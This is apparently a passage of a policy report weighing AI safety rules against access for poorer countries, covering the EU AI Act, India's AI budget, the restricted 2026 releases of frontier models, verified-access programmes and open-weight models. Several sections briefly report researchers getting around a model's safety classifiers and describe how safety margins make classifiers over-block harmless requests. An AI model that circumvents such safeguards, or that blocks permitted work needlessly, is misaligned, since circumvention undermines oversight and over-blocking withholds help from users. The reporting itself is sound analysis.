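Under the AI Act, companies have so far waited more for the rules than for approval. Suppliers will assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, and the easiest way for them to show compliance is to follow official technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard and counts about 35 planned standards.

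The EU had required testing before anyone had supplied the tests, the same problem the clinic faced, and it responded by postponing the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk uses such as education will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products will follow in August 2028.

Both sides can cite the postponement in support of their position. People who hold the access position can say that even the EU found its own requirements unworkable. But companies can still sell high-risk systems during the delay, so it postpones Europeans' protection rather than their access to the systems. Consumer groups told the Commission that postponement would send a bad signal to companies about to invest in compliance. Uncertainty is also a burden on AI developers, 52 of whom said in one consultation that doubt about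 the Act's scope and rules was the main obstacle to complying with it.

### Products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products reached Europe months later than other places. The usual examples involve privacy or competition law, though people often blame safety rules for the delays.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in July 2023, four months after the US and Britain | Privacy |
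| Meta's AI assistant | Put off in June 2024, arrived in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Competition |

Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had given it too little information about Bard, and it asked Meta to delay training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple attributed its delay of Apple Intelligence in Europe to the Digital Markets Act, which can require it to open its features to rivals. Europeans could already use it on a Mac, which that law did not cover, so fear of safety rules can't have been the reason for the delay on other devices.

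Italy comes closest to being an example of a safety requirement restricting access. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data and also to its failure to check users' ages.

The AI Act could not have required any of these delays, because its first provisions began to apply only in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. Companies do sometimes react to a law before it applies. For example, investment in European start-ups that sell to consumers fell after GDPR was adopted but before it was enforced. Still, it is sensible to believe a company that names a different law as its reason and has no obvious motive to protect the AI Act's reputation.

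These cases support the claim that regulation can delay products by months. They are poor evidence that *safety* requirements do, and they have almost no bearing on poorer countries. India, for example, got Bard in May 2023, two months before France and Germany.

Better examples of safety requirements restricting access come from frontier models, whose restricted releases in 2026 kept people out on safety grounds, and from medicines, which have a long record of approval delays. Among ordinary AI tools, the best-documented case is the chest-scan programme in English hospitals, where safety checks probably accounted for less than a third of the delay.

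### How much of the budget goes to safety

The claim that safety takes money from access is easy to check where a government publishes its budgets for both, as India does. The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year programme, approved in March 2024, to expand computing power, skills and the use of AI. The government set out the programme's budget in crore (units of ten million rupees) in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament.

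| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The IndiaAI Mission budgets about $2.5 million for safety over five years, a fifth of what it sets aside for overheads and contingencies. Moving that money to computing would raise the computing budget by 0.45%. The Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* says the mission has made more than 38,000 graphics processors available to start-ups and universities at affordable rates. If the number of processors rose in proportion to the budget, the safety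 money would add about 170.

India has also had trouble spending what it allocated. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government cut its estimate for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. That ₹1,200 crore cut is almost 59 times the whole five-year safety allocation, so safety isn't what is holding the mission back.

Some of the "access" money also does not help a rural nurse use AI. Over 85% of the more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies went to developing Indian generative AI models. Some of these models may eventually serve people whose languages foreign companies neglect, but for now the subsidy competes for funding with connections and training far more than safety does. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) similarly argues that indebted governments in general have little room for costly AI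 industrial policy, but could still help businesses adopt AI by governing better.

The Indian figures show allocations rather than actual spending, may not include safety work listed under other headings, and exclude what companies spend on compliance. The small share also shows only that safety displaces little now, perhaps because India does so little of it. But even a tenfold increase would bring it to just 2% of the mission's budget. Crowding out becomes a real problem in small programmes, as in the earlier example of a ministry with $2 million that would have to spend half of it on testing. It may also be a bigger problem for staff than for money. If a country has a few dozen engineers who can evaluate a model, those who do so are not building something else, a loss that budget figures don't include.

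### Safety as a luxury good

African governments might still neglect safety because they believe they can't afford it. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements about AI from ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of the union and 13 countries. All 13 national strategies put a high emphasis on development. On safety, Iluobe and Selvan rated two high (Nigeria and Morocco), five medium or medium-high, and six low. When governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about power concentrating in a few companies or the dangers of frontier models.

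One explanation Iluobe and Selvan consider is that safety is "something of a luxury good", which governments attend to once they have met basic needs. A health minister with too few nurses has good reason to postpone worrying about a risk that seems distant. The businessman Tony Elumelu, whom they quote, goes further and says that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks electricity.

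They find this explanation incomplete. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already reached African countries, so safety is already needed there. They also argue that politics affects how severe the trade-off seems, because large technology companies influence governments' priorities and optimistic talk about AI makes caution look like obstruction. They conclude that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial".

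Their own ratings give another reason to doubt the luxury explanation, which implies that richer countries should generally pay more attention to safety. The strategies of Rwanda and Ethiopia, among the poorest countries in the sample, rate medium-high, while that of much richer Egypt rates low. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the question, and Ethiopia's leaders barely mention safety in their speeches, despite its strategy's rating.

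The study can't show that the trade-off is artificial, because it examines what governments say, not what they spend. But it does create a problem for the access position. If most African governments have given safety so little attention, their own safety requirements can hardly be what keeps their people from using AI. Segun and colleagues' finding that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any concrete activity on AI safety suggests the same. Any safety requirements that do restrict access there are more likely to come from foreign governments and companies.

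## Restricted release of the strongest models in 2026

In 2026 two American companies and the American government kept the strongest AI models from most of the world for weeks or months at a time, and all three cited security. These restricted releases are the most direct test of the access position so far. People gained and lost permission to use a model, sometimes within days, while prices and power supplies changed little.

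### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026). It could also write code to exploit such flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

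Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell openly. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The 12 partners it named were mainly American technology companies and banks, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. According to a Bloomberg report cited by ThePrint, unauthorised users got into the model through a contractor's systems on the day of the announcement.

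On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Free Press Journal names seven of the countries: India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. It also relays a *Financial Times* report that the new members included Samsung, NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Swift, which carries messages between banks. India is the only one of the seven countries that isn't rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia. Some of the unnamed countries, of which there are at least eight, may be in those regions.

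Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a few places, but it works against small countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even a system that everyone in the country relied on would fall short of that figure. The measure also leaves out how badly an attack would affect people, although poorer states are probably less able to recover.

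### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI relied more on identity checks. Neowin reported that in April OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work, to thousands of developers, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a select few. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company had by May.

| Level | Who can use it | Security work allowed |
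|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Ordinary secure programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Analysing malicious software, assessing flaws, checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |

OpenAI trained the most restricted version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one. Verification therefore determined which requests the model would carry out for a person, while its ability was about the same for everyone.

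OpenAI's approach was more open than Glasswing for most security teams, though OpenAI still chose who could use its top level. On 22 June it also began letting vetted security companies build its verified access into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A bank that can't qualify on its own could then buy protection from a company that has qualified.

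In both schemes a private company decides who qualifies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for levels of access, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. It also notes that the practice is older than Mythos, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

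### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing members. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

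Nine weeks after Anthropic called this class of model too dangerous to release, anyone who could buy Claude could use one for most purposes. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, so investment in safety seems to have widened access quickly. But a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of these hacking abilities. The launch was consistent with that statement only because Anthropic withheld those abilities from all Fable 5 users, including those with a good reason to use them.

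Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. The order used export controls, which normally limit what a company may send abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview.

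The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on sale could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the shutdown prevented almost no harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but outsiders had little evidence to dispute it because the government's letter had given no details of the danger.

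In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but said this order did not meet that standard. It argued that if the government recalled models over every narrow gap in a safeguard, no company could launch a new frontier model. Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'* that by 24 June the order had also led to a lawsuit against the government.

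Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that these were roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations at first, while Anthropic kept negotiating for its other partners.

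The 19-day shutdown probably did most users little harm, since few could have come to depend on a three-day-old model and Opus 4.8 still worked. A clinic's chatbot, for example, could have carried on with the older model. The order may have done more damage to trust in American suppliers. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that foreign banks began to diversify their AI suppliers for fear of another sudden cut-off. A health ministry about to sign a long contract has the same reason to want a second supplier.

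Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. Otherwise, only foreigners would have lost it. Both companies now verify more of their users, which makes it safer to offer those users powerful tools but could also make the next such order easier to apply to foreigners alone.

### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody has published

The government treated OpenAI more gently. In late June it asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began on 26 June with about 20 government-approved companies, which it did not name. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests had found that the strongest version did not reach the level the company calls critical for cyberattacks.

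Technical staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and the administration then dropped its restrictions (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), so most people waited about two weeks.

| Restriction | People kept out | How long |
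|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | All but about 50 organisations, later about 200 | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 |
| Export order on Fable 5 | Everyone | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | All but about 20 companies at first | About 2 weeks |

The request to OpenAI stemmed from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It gives officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the export order came ten days later, so OpenAI had already seen the government use other powers when it received the request.

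The administration finished its rules for this testing in August but had not released them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out.

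This is much closer to what Jeremy Howard feared than the published laws of California and New York are, because a small developer can't prepare for conditions it isn't allowed to read. So far, though, the known delays have affected two of the largest AI companies.

Conner leaves open whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a good deal to poorer countries. If the rules do, Kenya's membership in the network of safety institutes will be less useful. RUSI contrasts the American scheme, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers, with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out regulators' powers to evaluate models.

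### How a safety margin works

Fable 5's safeguards show how a stricter setting differs from a better classifier. Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, and a classifier needs a cutoff somewhere in that range. Because the classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic sets the cutoff well inside the harmless part. The harmless requests that fall on the dangerous side of the cutoff are the *safety margin*.

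The margin blocks dangerous requests that look somewhat milder than they are. It also means that someone who finds a trick for getting slightly past the cut will usually reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says this happened in the case that led to the June order. The margin also causes false positives, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

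The two revisions since then had opposite effects on harmless requests. The June fix caught the method that Amazon's researchers had found, but Anthropic acknowledges, without giving a figure, that the fix also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The August revision diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

At launch, Fable 5 passed nearly every biology question to the weaker model. After the revision, Anthropic expected it to pass on far fewer everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, the kind a rural nurse would ask. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug research.

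Anthropic made the June fix in about two weeks, and its product stayed off until the government was satisfied. It had no such deadline for the August change to its biology classifier and spent longer on it, writing detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asking experts to comment and retraining the system. The difference fits the earlier prediction that a developer in a hurry will choose the strict setting. But two cases in different fields don't prove it, and the June fix had to close a gap while the August change was meant to let more requests through.

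The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, not just the mistaken ones, and comes from Anthropic's own testing. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but doesn't report how many it misses. Some of the improvement may come from raising the threshold for flagging a request.

Anthropic also says that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months", which is believable because the revision came 59 days after the launch. The early launch did not set biologists back, because Opus 4.8 answered their blocked questions, and they would have kept using that model if Anthropic had waited. Everyone else got a stronger model two months sooner. The strict safeguard widened access in this case, but only because a good second model was available to answer the blocked requests.

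### Why defenders went first

The argument for giving defenders early access is that their work takes longer, so attackers who received a powerful model at the same time would be ready first. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get customers to install it.

People outside the programme benefit too. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, according to Free Press Journal. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lagos that is not part of Glasswing can install the fix. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how many people the programme protects.

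However, finding flaws is now easier than checking and repairing them, which Anthropic itself says has become the bottleneck. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security organisations wrote that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. ThePrint cites an estimate by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. India's cybersecurity agency now tells organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours, but the country's public banks and government departments do not install them that quickly.

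A surge of software fixes elsewhere may therefore put institutions that update slowly at new risk before it protects them. A clinic that updates its computers twice a year would probably gain more from a technician than from a place in Glasswing. Paying for that technician is a safety investment that does not require any AI company's permission.

### The complaint of those left out

India's case was stronger than the clinic's, because much of the software it needs to protect is its own. Microsoft and Apple can't fix flaws in Aadhaar, the national identity system, or in the payments network, which handles over 18 billion transactions a month. Within ten days of the Mythos announcement, the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic to let them test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Kazim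 Rizvi, who founded the Indian think tank The Dialogue, called the exclusion "a security and sovereignty concern".

Hundreds of millions of people depend on these systems, so they would have met the scale criterion that Anthropic described in June. No Indian organisation was among the partners named in April. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that by late May the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software against Mythos. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations, which it did not name, joined Glasswing in June.

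India gained access after about two months, helped by its huge market and by ministers whom Anthropic would want to answer. Most poorer countries have neither. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted in early June that Britain's AI Security Institute had access and that the EU had received an offer, while "the rest of the world is excluded". It warned that governments and central banks could end up depending on American companies for their security, and recommended that countries pool what they know about threats, starting with the institutes' network, and bargain with the companies as a group.

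India, which had been asking for Mythos, also restricted access itself by barring its banks from using the model, according to Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears*. A bank that scans its software with a foreign company's AI exposes its weak points to that company and to anyone who breaks into the company's systems. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reports that the government was pressing to have Claude run on computers in India, so it may have wanted the model's help on terms it could control. If the Regulation Asia report is right, a developing country's own safety requirement kept a frontier model from its institutions.

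### How much of the restriction safety explains

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued soon after the Mythos announcement that access to the best models would become scarce for several reasons at once. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, describes four pressures:

- **Misuse.** A model that helps attackers goes first to defenders, then to customers the company trusts, and to the public only later.
- **Copying.** Competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. A company that has a few months to earn back its costs will want to know who its customers are.
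- **Computing power.** Another copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing to supply, but every answer from a frontier model occupies expensive chips. When chips run short, serving one customer means turning away another.
- **American strategy.** A government that can decide who gets a model for security reasons can also use that power in a trade dispute.

These pressures reinforce one another. Suppliers in most industries want a country's business, but one that is already short of chips loses little by refusing it, especially if serving that country brings legal costs and trouble with Washington. Leicht expects cheaper computing to help less than people hope, because it will make this year's best model affordable next year, when countries will need a better one to compete.

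All four pressures were visible by the summer. Fable 5 had a classifier to detect attempts to copy it. Anthropic planned from the start to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until the company had enough computing capacity. When Mythos 5 became available again, American organisations got access first.

Other developments fit Leicht's forecast less well. He thought most people might never get direct access to new frontier models except through limited products. But Anthropic sold Fable 5 directly to developers everywhere it operates, with no approval needed, and the public waited two weeks for GPT-5.6, not the months he had predicted. He also wrote that frontier capabilities were growing more expensive. Mythos Preview cost more than $20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, Fable 5 cost $10, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists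 the latest restricted model at $8. Anthropic still caps use, however, so the lower price does not end the shortage.

If Mythos Preview had been useless to criminals, Anthropic would probably have sold it in April, although perhaps not to everyone at once. So the danger of misuse explains why there was a restriction, but not why a US company got Mythos 5 back before a Japanese one that had met the same security conditions.

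Some gaps in access have no stated reason. Until late September 2026, anyone who opened Claude in the Democratic Republic of the Congo saw a notice that it was unavailable there. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) recounts how people got around this with software that hid their location. Then the country's digital ministry announced that Claude was available, after what it called official outreach to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed. The lack of access mattered far more to Congolese users than the 19 days without Fable 5, since they had no older Claude model to fall back on.

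Leicht proposes that countries offer American companies land and cheap power for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, and withdraw the power if a company breaks the deal. This might work for France or South Korea, but a country that can't reliably power its clinics has little to offer. His other main proposal is to make the world harder to attack, for example by screening orders for dangerous biological material, so that companies and governments have less reason to hold models back. Poorer countries would share in the wider access even if others paid for this investment in safety.

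### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic has since moved from choosing members towards accepting applications. In August it first widened access to the model's results. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, and security companies could start building it into their products (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws or a repair but can't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which poorer countries use as much as richer ones do.

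Since October, security workers have been able to apply for access to the model itself at one of three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms.

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test defences | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
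| Specialized Access | The same for power grids, aircraft systems and bank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

This is a large change from April. An independent researcher in Nairobi with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for a Mythos model and expect an answer in two days. The published conditions do not include nationality. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week, which partly answers RUSI's question about recourse, though Anthropic still makes the decision.

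The conditions still favour established organisations. People on Claude's free plan can't apply. Organisations need a business registration number and must replace the digital keys to their systems at least once a week. From 15 December, even the lowest level will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. The middle level adds background checks on staff and proof of expertise, such as professional certificates. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable for a tool that can break into computers, but like the compliance costs of the AI Act, they burden the smallest teams most.

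Whether a person is verified may come to matter more than which model they can buy. On one of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Ordinary customers can already buy the model that scored higher on this test, but its safeguards determine how much of that ability they can use.

Anthropic's descriptions of the August and October changes give no breakdown by country, so it is unclear how far the regions missing in June have caught up. African organisations gained a new way to buy ordinary Claude models in October, when Cassava Technologies became an authorised reseller through Amazon's Bedrock. But Anthropic's security programme is most limited on Bedrock. The programme admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from its data storage rules, because Bedrock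 doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that the programme normally requires.

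## Open-weight models as a route to access

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't require a passport, a registered business or a background check. These models are the obvious alternative for countries that had to wait for Mythos.

### What a download provides

A health ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep patients' records inside the country. It also decides when to change versions, so a supplier's update doesn't force nurses to grade the chatbot's answers again. The ministry can also retrain the model. HelpMum did this with Meta's small model and halved the critical issues in its answers about maternal health.

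No foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, made this point within days of the June export order, complaining that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

But this protects only the versions a country already has. An essay from Brookings points out that developers alone decide what to share, and that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both became less open. OpenAI has since released open-weight models again, which shows that a company can change its policy in either direction. ORF Middle East, a think tank, also notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data secret, so a buyer may inherit biases or hidden weaknesses without being able to trace them.

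The bigger obstacle is computing power. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) summarises a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the biggest needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs about 4 gigabytes and can run on a laptop.

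Most downloads of open-weight models are of small ones. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the smallest don't generate text. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts only models that do, and finds that about 75% of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. So a clinic that uses an open model is rarely running one reported to rival Claude.

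Few African developers could run a large open-weight model. Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African network, in which 1% had specialised AI chips on site and 4% paid to use them over the internet. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools. Only about half the people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and the region's countries average 87 blackouts a year.

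Staff and funding are scarce too. The Social Science Research Council cites estimates that Africa has 1% of the world's AI talent, between 5,000 and 62,000 people. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the world's venture capital for AI.

A ministry without its own chips can rent them. Several companies can host the same open model, so if one withdraws, the ministry can move to another without changing its chatbot. This protects fairly well against a cut-off, but it means sending patients' records off-site and often abroad.

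### Why African developers choose open models

African developers choose models based on price, access and agency, according to Munga (2026) in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment article. Many have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but she warns against interpreting this as choosing China.

Her best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan model that works in many languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but moved to Google's Gemma, an American open model, for newer work because it suited Ugandan users better. Small Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, and fit on a phone. They also handle speech, which matters where many people can't read.

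Munga doesn't include safety among the reasons she gives. But her evidence is a set of examples, so it can't show how many developers considered safety, or how many wanted a closed model and couldn't get one. According to a *New York Times* passage reproduced by Human Progress, thousands of African developers turned to Chinese models in the past year, including makers of teaching tools in Nigeria and chatbots in Ghana.

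Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed ones. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 also beat Fable 5 in one test of web page design. On a broader ranking, the best open models matched closed ones after two to five months. The US government's testing centre found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese open model released in April, according to ORF Middle East.

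Chinese models now lead in open-weight AI by most counts. Hugging Face (2026) reports that they made up 41% of downloads over a year. Lambert and Brand put cumulative downloads by March 2026 at 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. They also found that 70% of the new models adapted from existing ones in February were built on Chinese models.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated software can download the same model repeatedly, while a hospital network may download it once and serve thousands of patients. These counts also group models by where they were made, so they can't show how much of this activity is in poorer countries.

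### The argument that restriction backfires

Some people conclude that restricting open models would make the world less safe. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes this case from Brazil, where he advises the government of the Federal District. Most countries can't train an advanced model, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Downloading is one of the few ways for the rest to have AI of their own. If governments restrict it without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects three things to happen:

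- People use unapproved tools in secret.
- Countries depend more on foreign cloud services.
- Users move to suppliers outside Western regulation.

The premise about computing power is well supported, but the evidence for the predicted shift is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey is more relevant, but it concerns workplace rules about chatbots. Neither example shows what happens when a government restricts open-weight models.

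The three outcomes also probably wouldn't all reduce supervision. A foreign cloud company can see how customers use a model and can close an account, but neither is possible with a copy running on a private computer. A country that had to switch from downloads to the cloud would lose independence, but its AI use would be easier to monitor. The argument works better against restrictions on closed models, because those restrictions may push people from a supervised system to an unsupervised one.

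Another version of the argument is that restricting open models would shut out independent researchers who find faults the developer missed. Gomes says little about this, but Brookings argues that outsiders can examine a shared model and retrain it to be safer. The research on languages supports this. The safety institutes' joint test used two open-weight models, and researchers could see why refusals fail in Twi and Hausa only because they could look inside the models. Outsiders can test closed models only by sending them questions, and the company can refuse access. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, told Brookings about meeting scepticism when asking for access.

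Gomes wants openness only with controls, which he proposes building into chips so that the hardware could prove what somebody had used it for. An international body would oversee the system, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. His starting rules would make chips record every training run above a set size. But he says the most dangerous changes to a model take almost no computing power, so they would fall below any such threshold. Older chips would also stay outside the system for years.

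He concedes that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that they may achieve less than they seem to if people go elsewhere.

### Whether the 2026 restrictions moved users

The 2026 restrictions on American models partly test this claim. If restricting closed models drives people to open ones, the open models' share should have jumped after the June export order.

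The best available data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. ORF Middle East gives the share of OpenRouter traffic that went to Chinese models before the order. The shares for the months afterwards can be calculated from weekly totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

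| Period | Chinese models' share of tokens |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Under 2% |
| April 2026 | Over 45% |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 48% |
| 5–11 October 2026 | 50% |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | 53% |

The share rose by about 2.4 percentage points per month before April and about 1.1 per month afterwards, with no sign of a lasting jump. Chinese models have led American ones every week since the week beginning 27 April, which was more than six weeks before the order. DeepSeek had released V4 on 24 April at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, so price is a more likely explanation for the lead than fear of a cut-off.

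These data could easily miss a smaller effect. They include no weekly figures for June or July, so a brief surge during the 19-day shutdown would not show. The later figures leave more than a third of traffic unassigned in some weeks, probably because they cover only the most popular models, so the true Chinese share may have risen faster. The Chinese share also includes some closed models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who already switch easily between suppliers, while a ministry or a bank would take much longer to switch.

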